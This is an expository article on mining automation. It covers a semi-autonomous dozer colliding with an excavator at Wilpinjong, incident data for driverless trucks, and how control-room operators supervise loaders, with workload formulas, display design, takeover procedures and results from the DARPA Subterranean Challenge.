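At Wilpinjong, an open-cut coal mine in New South Wales, semi-autonomous dozers push away the rock that covers the coal. Each dozer works in its own lane, or slot. An operator drives the first push by remote control, and the dozer can then make up to 12 passes before the operator has to reconnect. On 27 May 2019, one of these dozers reversed into a 120-tonne excavator with a driver inside.

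The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes the events leading up to the collision. At the start of the shift, the excavator driver saw that the ridge of loose rock supposed to separate him from the dozers was in place behind slot 16. The ridge later disappeared or wore down, and supervisors did not notice. After lunch, the driver discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee supervising the dozers and the trainee's instructor, but they did not go over where each dozer was working. The driver assumed that all three dozers had moved to the southern end during his break, but one was still in slot 16.

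At 1.30 p.m. the excavator operator began clearing loose rock from the wall behind the slots, working south. The excavated material blocked his view of the dozers. The excavator had no equipment for the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other tracking system, so its position was not available to the dozers or the trainee.

Meanwhile, the trainee was watching a second dozer. When the third dozer stopped pushing, the trainee switched to it to look for the fault. Views from the dozer in slot 16 appeared only in a small panel at the side of the screen. At about 1.40 p.m. the excavator passed the end of the ridge and entered the slot, and the reversing dozer hit it from behind.

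The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres into the wall, then kept reversing toward its programmed coordinates, hitting the excavator several more times. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first impact, when the control system detected that its tracks were slipping. The excavator driver tried to radio the control room, but other people were using the channel. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's preliminary report, *Dozer and excavator collision* (2019), he had no other way to stop the dozer. He was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the excavator's ladder.

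A driver in the dozer's cab would probably have done better, because even one who had failed to see the excavator would have felt the first impact and stopped. A remote operator driving only that dozer would have had its rear camera on the main display and might have noticed the excavator in time. The trainee had the authority to stop the dozer but was working on another machine, so having a person on the loop did not protect the excavator driver.

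People's decisions nevertheless put the excavator in the dozer's path. Workers had not maintained the ridge, which was an unreliable barrier anyway because the dozers moved so often. The mine's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard, but the mine decided it was not reasonably practicable.

After the collision, the mine set up its control system to stop any dozer that comes within 20 metres of the centre of the excavator. Workers in the area now carry a device that can stop every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres. Neither safeguard relies on the supervisor looking at the right screen. The changes increase both automation and human control by giving the control system and the people at risk more power to stop the machines.

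### Fewer incidents, but different ones

The Western Australian summaries do not include operating hours, so they cannot show whether autonomous trucks have more or fewer incidents than trucks with drivers. Mining companies have those hours. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analyses 998 truck incidents at a single mine, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, as the mine introduced autonomous trucks, the overall rate fell from 590 incidents per million hours to 51.

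The mine had opened only in 2013, so some of that improvement may have come from more experienced staff and better roads. The kinds of incidents also changed. Network failures stopped trucks abruptly and often made them leave their lanes. The trucks could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, and some slid out of their lanes when an object suddenly appeared. Slides on wet roads made up 27 percent of the autonomous trucks' incidents.

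Rio Tinto reported 0.27 collision near-misses per million truck hours at its autonomous surface sites and 2.76 at its other surface sites. Most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that they may differ from sites elsewhere in ways other than automation. BHP reported 75 percent fewer collisions at Jimblebar, which uses autonomous trucks, than at its mines without them. These figures come from companies that have invested heavily in automation, but the differences are large and in the same direction. Driverless trucks probably have fewer collisions overall but cause some that a driver would easily have avoided.

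The number of official reports is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. The study of Jimblebar found 998 incidents, with and without drivers, in about five years, while the state's database yielded 61 involving automated machines from all the state's mines in more than eleven years. Most of that difference is probably due to reporting rules, because companies log many minor incidents they do not have to report. After an incident with an autonomous truck at Goonyella, in Queensland, a spokesman for the Western Australian regulator told Mining Monthly that there was not enough information to reach any conclusions.

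The records also change over time. Western Australia moved its health and safety alerts to a new series in 2022. According to the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Mines safety significant incident reports* page, older reports may have been revised or deleted. Recent publications can also include old incidents. The 2014 collision at Jimblebar appears in the NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 4 April 2025* (2025), so counting entries by publication date would put it in the wrong decade.

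Haight and Burgess-Limerick obtained 91,957 American reports of injuries and near-misses from 2010 to 2020. A text search found 76 that seemed to involve automation, but none involved automated mining equipment. Most concerned machines such as palletizers, conveyors and automatic doors, often after somebody had bumped a switch or mistaken which mode the machine was in. The absence of reports about automated mining equipment is weak evidence that it is safe. Australia and Canada had 60 percent of the world's automated fleets by 2022, so the United States may have had too few to produce many reports. The search would also miss an incident if its description didn't mention that the machine was automated.

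Incident records rarely capture the injuries that automation prevents, because when an empty cab prevents an injury, usually nothing happens that a mine would report. One of the 61 Western Australian incidents is an exception. In January 2018, lightning struck an autonomous truck on a ramp and a tyre exploded, damaging the cab. The regulator recorded a potentially serious occurrence, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest calling it a serious incident avoided by automation, because a driver could have been in the cab.

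### Automated machines underground

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from semi-autonomous loaders, even though mines have used them for almost two decades. They attribute this partly to mines keeping people out of the loaders' zones. The loaders have therefore had few chances to hit anybody. The researchers also give no operating hours, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the absence of injuries.

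Closing a zone does not protect people who are already inside it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that automated equipment has started in a closed area with several working faces while people were at another face. They do not say how often this happened, which machines were involved or who started them. A person in the cab might not have known about a crew at another face either. Someone needed to account for everyone in the area before any machine started, and a system that tracked each worker could have helped.

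Control room staff can also make mistakes with automated systems underground. At one metal mine, staff fill trains, crush ore and hoist it to the surface from a control room. They use the phrase "do a number 22" for trying to load a 22nd wagon on a train that has only 21. Someone has also overloaded the hoist, and the automation carried out the bad instruction. The resulting damage was serious, but nobody was hurt because nobody was near the hoist. Inexperienced operators are more likely to make these errors.

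Remote control works only if the machine responds to commands. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Uncontrolled movement of remote-controlled mining equipment* (December 2023) warned of several incidents in underground coal mines in which machines kept running for a short time after operators gave the command to stop. Investigators found controls stuck in the operating position. The operators were fully in charge and made the right decision, but the equipment did not carry it out immediately.

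Taking the driver out of the cab protects the driver, but other people can still be in danger. If the machine catches fire, smoke can reach people in other tunnels. Mining Monthly reported in February 2024 that miners had run for shelter when a remote-controlled loader caught fire. Safe to Work (2025) reported another loader fire during remote operation, which led the New South Wales regulator to issue recommendations.

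### The people on board

Conventional machines still kill and injure their drivers. In July 2020, a driver in Western Australia died when his loader fell about 25 metres into an open stope, a large chamber left by mining. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 283* explains that he was preparing to build a safety barrier about six metres from the edge. No physical barrier kept the loader back, and its shape limited his view ahead. The regulator's magazine, ThinkSafe (2021), noted that similar falls kept happening because mines were not applying known safeguards consistently.

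This case is a very strong argument for taking the driver out of the cab. A remote operator might have made the same mistake, perhaps more easily when seeing the edge through a camera, but would have survived. The loader would still have gone into the stope, so a mine would need the barrier whoever was driving.

Equipping a machine for remote operation is not enough to keep people out of danger. Mining Monthly's *Serious injuries for operator after loader plunges 20m* describes a loader that was equipped for remote operation, but a person was driving it manually when it fell. An investigator would want to know why. If the remote system was out of order or unsuitable for the task, the mine had sent a person in to do work that the automation could not.

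At Dugald River, an underground mine in Queensland, a drill rig and a light vehicle fell about 15 metres into a void in February 2023. The rig's operator escaped with minor injuries, but two workers in the light vehicle died, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fall of equipment and persons into a stope void* (2023). Early findings suggested that loading on the level below had created the void. An autonomous rig would have kept its operator from falling, but it would have saved the two workers in the light vehicle only if they had no reason to be in the area.

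### When the rock fails

The clearest case in which automation may have saved a life is a rock fall that buried an autonomous drill. Haight and Burgess-Limerick call the incident a likely fatality avoided.

It is still an anecdote, without a date or an investigation report. A driller sitting in the rig might have heard a warning and moved back, or might have been away from it when the rock fell. But the hazard is well documented. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 14 March 2025* (2025) includes a ground failure at an underground metal mine while a drill rig was boring holes for roof support. At the Hamlet gold mine in Western Australia, a rock fall killed someone while a vertical shaft was being drilled, and a court later fined the contractor (Safety Solutions, *$540K fine for underground mining contractor after fatal rock fall*). Even experienced crews cannot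 predict every fall, so keeping people out from under the rock protects them from falls that better judgement would miss.

Coal mines have the same problem, with a larger crew at the face. The five people burned in the 2020 methane explosion at Grosvenor were at the far end of the longwall, three of them up to 260 metres from the main entrance to the face. According to the official inquiry, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, two pressure waves strong enough to knock a person over came 15 seconds apart. The power dropped, and the methane exploded briefly but intensely. In April 2025, rock in the roof of an underground coal mine in New South Wales suddenly released its stored energy and engulfed four workers in pulverized material, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 11 April 2025* (2025).

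The five workers at Grosvenor were hurt because they were at the face when the gas ignited. Automating the steering of the cutting machine would not have been enough to protect them. Remote supervision would have protected them only if it had allowed the mine to keep that end of the longwall empty. It would not have prevented the explosion, and someone would still have had to decide whether the mine was safe enough to keep cutting coal.

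## How people supervise machines from a control room

Loader operators at Northparkes work on the surface, each in front of three screens. One screen controls the automation as a whole, and another shows where the loaders are and lets the operator choose their next draw points. The third combines live video from one loader with a drawing of that loader between the tunnel walls. Joysticks and pedals imitate the controls in a loader's cab.

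Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe control room operators who do more than fill buckets. When a loader breaks down, its operator changes the sequence of draw points for the other loaders. An operator can also mark a worn stretch of roadway on the map and set a lower speed for loaders that cross it. Nobody in the control room can feel the bumps, so the operator relies on a crew underground to report the damage or on noticing the video shaking.

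### How many machines one person can serve

Northparkes let its production crews decide how many loaders each operator should run. One person could control four, but the crews found the mental load too tiring and judged three to be best. Some crews assigned each operator three particular loaders, while others let any of the three operators on shift take whichever loader needed attention. The study gives no measurements of fatigue or errors at three and four loaders, so the figure rests on the crews' informed judgement.

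Researchers who study teams of robots estimate the upper limit with a short formula:

maximum number of machines = NT / IT + 1

One operator can supervise NT/IT + 1 machines, where NT is the time a machine runs alone before it needs the operator, and IT is the time the operator then spends on it. While one machine runs alone, the operator can serve NT/IT others, and the 1 counts the first machine.

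Suppose a loader takes 180 seconds to haul, dump and return, and the operator takes 60 seconds to fill its bucket. One operator can then run at most 180/60 + 1, or four, loaders. Each loader needs the operator for 60 seconds of every 240-second cycle, so running four leaves the operator no free time, and running three leaves a quarter of the cycle free. The 180 and 60 seconds are assumptions, so the match with Northparkes is not evidence for the formula.

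The formula also treats every cycle as identical. In a real mine some buckets take three attempts and some hauls are short, so two loaders will often need the operator at once. The standard queueing model for one repairer looking after several machines gives an idea of the effect, because it keeps the same averages but lets both times vary randomly.

| Loaders | Operator's free time, regular cycles | Buckets per hour, regular cycles | Buckets per hour, varying cycles | Average wait for the operator, varying cycles |
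|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 | 28 | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 25% | 45 | 39 | 35 seconds |
| 4 | None | 60 | 48 | 62 seconds |

Under the formula's assumptions, a fourth loader adds 15 buckets an hour. When cycles vary, it adds about nine. A manager who looks only at output would still choose four loaders, even though each one then waits almost twice as long for attention.

Switching between loaders also takes time, because the operator has to work out where the new one is and what it was doing. If that takes 15 seconds, IT rises to 75 and the limit falls to 3.4, or three loaders in practice. Radio calls and breakdowns lower it further. The formula also has no term for fatigue, which was the reason the Northparkes crews gave for stopping at three.

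The formula's most serious omission is supervision. It counts NT as time in which the machine needs no attention, but an operator on the loop is supposed to be watching it. An operator with four loaders is always filling a bucket and cannot watch the other three. Even with three loaders, the operator has only a quarter of the time free to watch the others. The safety of the haul therefore has to depend on the loader's own sensors and on keeping people out of the zone, even if the operator's job description includes monitoring.

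### When the machines need less attention

If automatic bucket filling meant the operator needed only 20 seconds per cycle to check the result, the same formula would allow ten loaders. But experience at surface mines, where driverless trucks already do their whole cycle alone, suggests that the operator's remaining work would not be light.

In an interview by Pascoe, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, a truck controller said that one controller looks after 25 trucks on average and also plans their work. If each truck needed a minute of attention at a time, it would have to run alone for 24 minutes between requests. But requests don't arrive at even intervals. A network failure, a sliding truck and a breakdown can happen at once, while people in the pit are calling by radio and telephone. One controller asked "don't they listen to each other" when a call came in while the controller was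 still clicking through the software to deal with the previous one.

Controllers who had worked with both kinds of truck told another researcher, Chirgwin, that they had expected automation to make their jobs easier, but it had made them harder. Some worked six hours, and occasionally a whole shift, without a break because nobody could relieve them. They also had to write reports on events the system had already recorded. An experienced trainer told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that burn-out was common. Burn-out makes controllers leave, which increases the load on those who remain.

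Some of this overload comes from poor staffing and pointless paperwork, which a mine could fix without changing its machines. The evidence from underground is also more mixed. At one Australian mine, a loader operator said the mental workload was about the same as in the cab, while another said it was higher because concentrating became difficult after long periods of monitoring. A third recalled that conditions underground had added their own pressure. Li, in Edith Cowan University's *Digging Deeper Report Series*, lists reduced cognitive demands among the benefits of new mining technology and cognitive overload among its risks. Both can be true of the same job, because an operator may have little to do for an hour and then too much to handle when several things fail at once.

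A mine can work out how many machines each operator can supervise by adding them gradually. At a surface coal mine in Queensland, operators of semi-autonomous dozers started with two each and worked up to four. A mine should set the number by how operators cope on a bad shift, because on an ordinary shift they will seem able to take on another machine.

### Alarms and displays

The loaders at Northparkes originally sent their operators many fault alarms that only an engineer setting up the system would have needed. Operators had to acknowledge every alarm and got used to dismissing them. At least once, an operator failed to react to a critical error, with potentially serious consequences. The mine then cut the number of alarms.

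More warnings can make an operator less likely to notice the one that matters. A sensible rule is to interrupt the operator only when there is something for them to do, and to send everything else to a maintenance log. Someone has to review that log, or the warnings in it will still be missed.

Operators at Northparkes also suggested better displays. They were hitting the draw point walls with the loaders, so the designers made the scanner drawing change colour when a loader came close to a wall. The designers also added a sensor for wheel spin, which wears out loaders but is hard to see on video. The wheels in the drawing then changed colour when they slipped. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that both changes helped reduce damage, but give no figures. The wheel-slip display is the better evidence for colour cues, because the loaders' automatic brakes may have prevented most of the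 damage from the walls.

Both displays show the operator a result instead of data to interpret. An operator could judge the distance to the wall from the video, but not while also watching the bucket, the pile and the next loader in the queue. At Wilpinjong, by contrast, the view the trainee supervisor needed was in a small panel at the side of the screen.

The design of the controls can also cause mistakes. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a surface drill rig operated with a wireless game controller. The same buttons do different things depending on whether the rig is drilling, setting up or moving, so an operator who has lost track of the mode can give the wrong command. They recommend making the mode obvious, perhaps with a sound so that the operator doesn't have to look for it.

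The Northparkes operators kept a running list of faults and requests, and the manufacturer had staff permanently on site to act on it. At an underground metal mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, the train and hoist operators considered their new interface worse than the old one and said the designers had ignored their comments. These cases suggest that operators need a way to get a display changed, even if it is good when the mine buys it.

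### What the operator no longer hears or feels

A driver in the cab hears the engine labour and feels the wheels slip. Control room operators sometimes find substitutes for these cues that nobody designed. One at Northparkes could tell from the camera's shaking that the bucket had reached the ground. A software update that steadied the picture would remove that cue, even though it would look like an improvement.

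Restoring everything a driver senses in the cab does not always help a remote operator. Northparkes fitted microphones to its loaders, but the operators left the sound off because the noise bothered them more than the information helped. Researchers tested remote control of dozers for surface coal mines with different combinations of picture, sound and motion. Remote operators took longer than drivers in the cab to do a standard pushing task. Picture quality affected their performance most, and adding motion brought no further benefit.

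Those results do not apply to every machine. Drillers judge the ground partly by sound. On automated longwalls, operators say they lack sound and vibration and cannot see places without a camera. A mine therefore has to ask experienced operators what they learn from each cue, then decide how to supply that information. Sometimes a sensor and a change of colour convey it better than a loudspeaker.

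### Working apart from the crew

Some of what an operator needs to know comes from other people. In a paper for the 2026 World Mining Congress, *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas studied how loader operators keep track of what is happening underground. They interviewed ten people at an Australian mine that had begun automating in 2022, including five control room operators, and spent three days observing.

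The operators relied on screens and conversation, and both had gaps. The system gave only visual alarms. Operators did not all describe the same alerts. They commonly recognized camera and sensor faults, but not all of them mentioned conditions in the mine itself. The crew underground worked a different shift pattern, so the operators felt isolated and seldom spoke to colleagues there unless a task required it. They met once a week before a shift, and some had lost interest in these meetings.

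This isolation can affect safety as well as morale. Anyone who goes underground to collect a loader has to know what the control room operator has been doing in the area. Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues also found that handovers between shifts were short and varied from one operator to the next. At Northparkes, by contrast, automation left more time for handover because the loaders kept working through the shift change. The difference suggests that automation makes good handovers possible, but managers still have to set aside time for them.

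Five operators at one mine are too few to show how common these problems are, but research at Luleå University of Technology is consistent with these findings. The university's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026) presents Erik Lund's doctoral thesis, *Still in the Loop*, for which he reviewed earlier research, interviewed technology developers and studied an autonomous transport system at a Swedish mine. He concludes that operators become more central as their work shifts from driving to monitoring, interpreting and intervening, but that automation may also make the work more rule-bound and less social. *Autonomy for whom?*, a case study from the same university, reports very similar effects of driverless haulage at an open pit, but it may describe the same mine and so may not be independent confirmation.

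A more central role has drawbacks as well as benefits if the operator has more responsibility and less freedom to decide. Li lists reduced control over work among the risks. The Northparkes crews had more control, choosing how many loaders to run, how to divide them and who would train for the control room. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend giving operators as much control over the automation as possible, but observe that design engineers naturally tend to do the opposite. The engineers have a reason to limit control, because an operator who can change everything can also override a protection. A mine could do both by letting the crew set speeds, routes and workload while locking the functions that keep machines away from people.

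The location of the control room affects operators' safety and their contact with other staff. One mine kept its loader control room underground because that made communication with other staff easier. Others moved theirs to the surface or a city, which saves travel and attracts people who do not want to live near a remote mine. When one metal mine moved its control room for trains and hoisting to the surface, the operators came to like the convenience, but they lost touch with the maintenance crews and with how their own decisions affected repairs. Keeping operators underground to make communication easier gives up some of the safety that remote control was meant to provide. Shared shifts and regular visits would help them stay in touch with other staff with less risk.

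### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions that call for more than ordinary skill, but an operator who no longer does the work every day loses skill. A very reliable machine makes this worse, because its operator gets hardly any practice.

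If Bainbridge is right, automated drilling should leave people to drill the difficult holes while making them less skilled at it. Staff at the mines Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited reported both effects.

This fits well, but it rests on what staff said. Nobody compared the same drillers before and after automation, and a mine could also lose skill because its best drillers retired. Some of the difficulty may have nothing to do with practice. More time at the controls would help a driller who is out of practice, but one who cannot hear the drill hit a cavity needs a sensor or a place beside the rig.

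The argument does not apply to semi-autonomous loaders, whose operators still fill every bucket and so practise the hardest part of the cycle all day. Their skill at driving through the tunnels probably fades, but they seldom need it. If bucket filling were automated too, operators would do it only when the machine had failed, usually on a bad pile, and drillers' experience suggests they would gradually get worse at it.

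In February 2018, a worker at a surface mine manually drove an autonomous truck a short distance and parked it, and it rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that lost driving skill may have been the reason, although a practised driver could also park carelessly.

Bainbridge's argument does not show that mines should automate less. A manufacturer could try to automate the difficult situations as well, as Sandvik hopes to with its cabless drill rig. Most mining machines can also stop, unlike aircraft in flight. An operator's rusty skills are dangerous mainly when the operator has to act quickly, and stopping the machine first gives the mine time to find someone who knows what to do.

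### Takeover has to be built in

Lund, Johansson and Lööw (2024), in *The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology*, held five workshops with developers working on an autonomous mining system in a European research project. The developers expected people to keep the final say, but said that an autonomous system does not automatically let a person take over. They added that this ability can be difficult to build in, and that changing a task already under way introduces many uncertainties. Mining companies get the ability to take over if they ask for it. A mine therefore needs to specify it in the contract, because the mine may not be able to add it later.

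Evidence from outside mining supports letting operators switch between levels of autonomy. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports two experiments modelled on disaster response, one with a simulated robot and one with a real one. In navigation tasks, systems that allowed switching outperformed those with a single mode, such as pure teleoperation. However, a person driving a robot through a disaster site is already paying attention to it, whereas a loader operator may be taking over a machine they have not looked at for several minutes.

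The design should be based on that difference. The following procedure draws on the experience of the mines described above, and a mine would have to test it with its own operators before relying on it.

### What a request for help should show

When an operator accepts a loader's request for help, the main screen should automatically switch to that loader's camera view. It should show where the loader is, why it stopped, what it has already tried and whether it is now in manual or autonomous mode. The problem should be described in plain words, such as "Bucket stuck after two attempts", so that the operator knows what to do next without looking up a numbered fault code in a manual. The display should also show the positions of any people and other machines nearby, and what the loader will do when the operator releases the controls.

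Requests need an order of priority. A loader waiting for its next bucket loses a little production, whereas one that has detected a person in a closed zone needs immediate attention. A distinct sound would suit urgent requests, because operators filling a bucket may not notice a coloured light on another screen. If the sound is rare, they are less likely to get used to ignoring it.

If a robot decides for itself when to ask for help, the wording of its request matters even more, because the operator has to understand what the robot got wrong.

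### How long the operator has

The operator must have enough time to notice a request, finish or abandon the current task, understand the new situation and act. When one of the three loaders in the earlier example sends a request, the other two occupy the operator half the time. If the operator needs five seconds to notice the request, up to 60 to finish a bucket and 15 to understand the new situation, up to 80 seconds can pass before they act. A loader travelling at 13.5 kilometres an hour, the speed of an empty one in Espinoza Jara's simulation, would cover 300 metres in that time.

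The loader should therefore stop before it requests help, because the operator may be looking at another machine and can't be relied on to prevent a collision within a few seconds. Hazards that require such a fast response should be handled by systems on board the machine, like the automatic brakes at Northparkes.

An operator who notices danger should be able to stop a loader without first taking control of it. One button should stop the loader shown on the main screen, and another should stop every loader in the zone, so that the operator does not have to work out which machine is the problem.

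### What the machine does if nobody answers

If no operator answers a loader's request, the loader should stay where it is with its brakes on. After a fixed time, the request should pass to another operator, and then to the shift supervisor. This is easy for crews that share all their loaders. If each operator is assigned three particular machines, someone has to decide in advance who covers for whom, including during breaks.

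When a lost connection returns, the loader should stay stopped until a person has looked at the current picture and released it, because the situation around it may have changed, as the collision at Christmas Creek suggests. This will reduce production at mines with poor networks. Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues saw frequent Wi-Fi dropouts during their visit, which kept the operators from working consistently. A manager there would be under pressure to allow automatic restarts, but a more reliable network would be the better investment.

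The developers Lund and colleagues interviewed expected operators to handle small deviations remotely, but said people are needed on site when a machine loses its connection or a whole fleet goes down. The last step of the procedure is then to shut the zone and send in a crew. Stopping a machine is usually safe for people because nobody is on board, but a stopped loader may block an escape route or catch fire, so the procedure has to cover those cases too.

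Unanswered requests are also useful information. If requests regularly pass to a second operator, each operator has too many machines, whatever the formula allows.

### Video delay

The picture takes time to reach the control room, and the operator's command takes time to get back. An operator therefore steers by where the loader was, and the loader responds later still. Let t_d be the total delay in both directions, t_r the operator's reaction time, v the speed, a the braking rate and D the distance the operator can see ahead. To stop in time, the loader must satisfy

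v(t_d + t_r) + v²/(2a) ≤ D

If the operator can see 10 metres ahead and reacts in one second, and the loader brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed with no signal delay is 16.7 kilometres an hour. A delay of 0.5 seconds lowers it to 14.4, and a delay of 1.5 seconds lowers it to 11.0. A control system that measures the delay could automatically reduce the speed limit as the delay grows.

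Frozen video is more dangerous than delayed video, because a still image of an empty tunnel looks just like live video of one. The screen should show how old the image is, and the loader should stop if that age passes a set limit.

The other remedy is to make operators less dependent on the video. Some mines that drove loaders remotely through the entire cycle became safer but produced less, because operators drove more slowly when they could see and feel less. With local autonomy, the operator decides where the vehicle should go and the vehicle handles the immediate steering, so video lag does not delay every steering correction. Larsson, Broxvall and Saffiotti (2010) evaluated this approach in *An evaluation of local autonomy applied to teleoperated vehicles in underground mines*. A related thesis, *Unmanned operation of load-haul-dump vehicles in mining environments*, aims to make loaders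 productive with nobody on board and includes two operating modes.

Local autonomy helps more with driving than with digging, which still depends on the operator's view of the pile. An operator filling a bucket remotely therefore needs a fast connection and has to approach the pile slowly.

### Keeping the skills

The developers in the workshops thought an ordinary operator should need only an introduction and general computer skills to use the system in everyday production. But they also said that experience of manual control is key when the automation fails, and that future miners may have learned it only in theory, "which is not the same". A mine that hires for everyday production will therefore be short of people who can take over manually.

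Northparkes runs only semi-autonomous loaders, so in time it will have to train operators who have never driven a loader by hand. Kiruna also has manual loaders and can train their drivers for the control room, but only by keeping drivers underground. On some automated longwalls, miners rotate between the surface and the coal face, which spreads the sedentary work and maintains their knowledge of conditions underground. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that further automation will leave fewer places to rotate through.

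Simulators can supply some of the missing practice without exposing anyone to danger. A Chilean surface mine that was changing to driverless trucks interviewed more than 200 employees and accepted 80. It taught them to recognize trouble early enough to intervene, and certified them at levels based on hours in a simulator. But hours don't measure skill, since an operator could spend many of them on routine trips. A better test would present a rare failure without warning and record how long the operator took to understand it and whether they responded correctly.

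*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* says that operators' training and competency checks have to continue as mines modify their systems. A software update can change when a loader stops or what input it needs from the operator, so someone who passed last year's test may expect the wrong behaviour.

Operators will get practice at manual control only if the mine puts it on the roster. Even after automatic filling becomes routine, an operator could fill a few buckets by hand each shift, including some at difficult draw points, and drillers could do the same with a share of the holes. The mine would have to accept losing some production, since the machine could have done this work faster, in order to have someone capable when the machine can't do the job.

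## Trials of robots that decide more for themselves

One person can look after more machines only if each one needs less help. Researchers have tested how much help underground robots still need in a contest, on test courses and in a few working mines.

### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

In 2017, the US defence agency DARPA created a competition for robots that could map and search tunnels, caves and underground buildings. DARPA's *SubT* lists rescue efforts in collapsed mines among the situations the competition was meant to prepare for. Teams had to find objects such as helmets, ropes, drills and mannequins, and scored a point for each one they identified correctly and located to within five metres.

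The final took place in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. DARPA hid 40 objects and gave each team 60 minutes and 45 reports, so teams had few reports to spare for guesses, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022). Communications of the ACM reported that the obstacles included fog, muddy rails, rock falls and mining equipment.

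Once the robots had entered the course, only one person per team could communicate with them. The winning team's paper, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), explains that DARPA wanted to minimize human intervention and that the rule pushed teams to make their robots more autonomous. The rule also left a single supervisor to assign the robots' missions, take over when they got into trouble, decide when to drop radio relays, watch the sensor feeds and check each suspected object before reporting it.

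CERBERUS won after finding only 23 of the 40 objects, according to Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, also found 23 but lost the tie-break because it reported its last object slightly later. MARBLE came third with 18.

The organisers found that the human teammate often limited performance. One response is to give the supervisor less to do, as Team CoSTAR did. *NeBula* (2021) reports that a single supervisor with a large team of robots became a bottleneck because of the workload, even where the radio link was good. The team's software therefore gradually took over some of the supervisor's tasks.

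The finding can also be a reason to help supervisors work better. In earlier rounds, CERBERUS's supervisor used different computers for different robots, but the team put everything on one computer for the final. People also contributed to MARBLE's score. Its supervisor intervened manually five times, and the team scored seven of its 18 objects from the robots' camera images, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023). But two critical interventions took up 14 of the supervisor's 60 minutes, Biggie and Heckman report in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*.

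DARPA's rule partly caused the bottleneck by preventing teams from adding a second operator when one had too much to do, whereas a mine can add one. The contest shows that one person struggles to supervise a group of robots in an unfamiliar place, but it does not show whether automating more of the work is better than hiring another operator.

### The same robots with and without a supervisor

Robinson and colleagues measured what the supervisor adds by running 12 half-hour searches on an outdoor course at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. Each search used three or four robots and had 16 objects to find. In half the runs, an operator could redirect the robots or drive them. In the other half, the robots chose where to go, and safety staff stepped in only to prevent damage or injury. The two expert operators had each done about 100 earlier runs. An operator checked the robots' finds in every run because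 the automatic detectors produced too many false alarms.

| Course and operator | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found by robots choosing for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 16 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
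| Total | 90 | 81 |

Seven of the nine extra objects came from a single pair of runs. On the second course, an obstacle left only a narrow gap, and the robots working alone got stuck in one area. In the matching run, the operator got them past the obstacle. Across the other five pairs, the totals were 76 and 74, and the 74 includes two objects that the operator submitted just after time ran out.

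The operators drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per run. They mostly used what the researchers call directed autonomy, in which the operator sets priorities, such as which area to explore first, and the robots decide the rest. This suggests that in a mine, a person helps most when something unusual blocks the robots and much less while they are making progress.

Two features of the experiment may have biased the comparison in opposite directions. Each operator did the directed run first, so they had already seen the objects when they checked the images from the autonomous run. But they could not correct an object's label or position in the autonomous run, even if the picture showed a mistake. The safety staff made two emergency stops in the directed runs and three in the autonomous ones, too few to show which was safer.

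Intervention can also do harm. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who lacked confidence in the robots took control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged. After watching the autonomous runs, the operators said they would intervene less in future.

Natural caves were also much harder than the Brisbane course. In four one-hour runs in Queensland caves, the same team had correctly reported only 16 of 44 objects, although an operator was available throughout.

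### Shared autonomy at the draw point

Ruiz-del-Solar's loading system involves a person only when something goes wrong. It divides the job into six steps, and if one of the first five fails, the controller requests one of two kinds of help from an operator.

| Step | What the loader does | What the operator does if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the pile | Finds the rock and checks whether it is suitable for loading | Positions the loader in front of the pile |
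| Position | Lines up so that driving forward will bring it into the pile | Positions the loader in front of the pile |
| Charge | Lowers the bucket and accelerates into the pile | Completes the load and backs out |
| Dig | Works the bucket into the rock | Completes the load and backs out |
| Pull back | Reverses and shakes the bucket | Completes the load and backs out |
| Weigh | Estimates how much rock is in the bucket | – |

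After either kind of help, the controller resumes operating the loader for the next step, so a person supplies only the judgement or manoeuvre that the loader could not.

Ruiz-del-Solar's group has tested the system in two working mines. In a copper mine in northern Chile that uses sublevel stoping, the researchers spent six months testing the digging step on a loader with an 11-ton bucket. They tested pile identification only on data recorded during those trials. The loader made 81 attempts to complete 30 full loads. Seven attempts failed because the loader registered contact with the pile too early. The buckets were 90 percent full on average.

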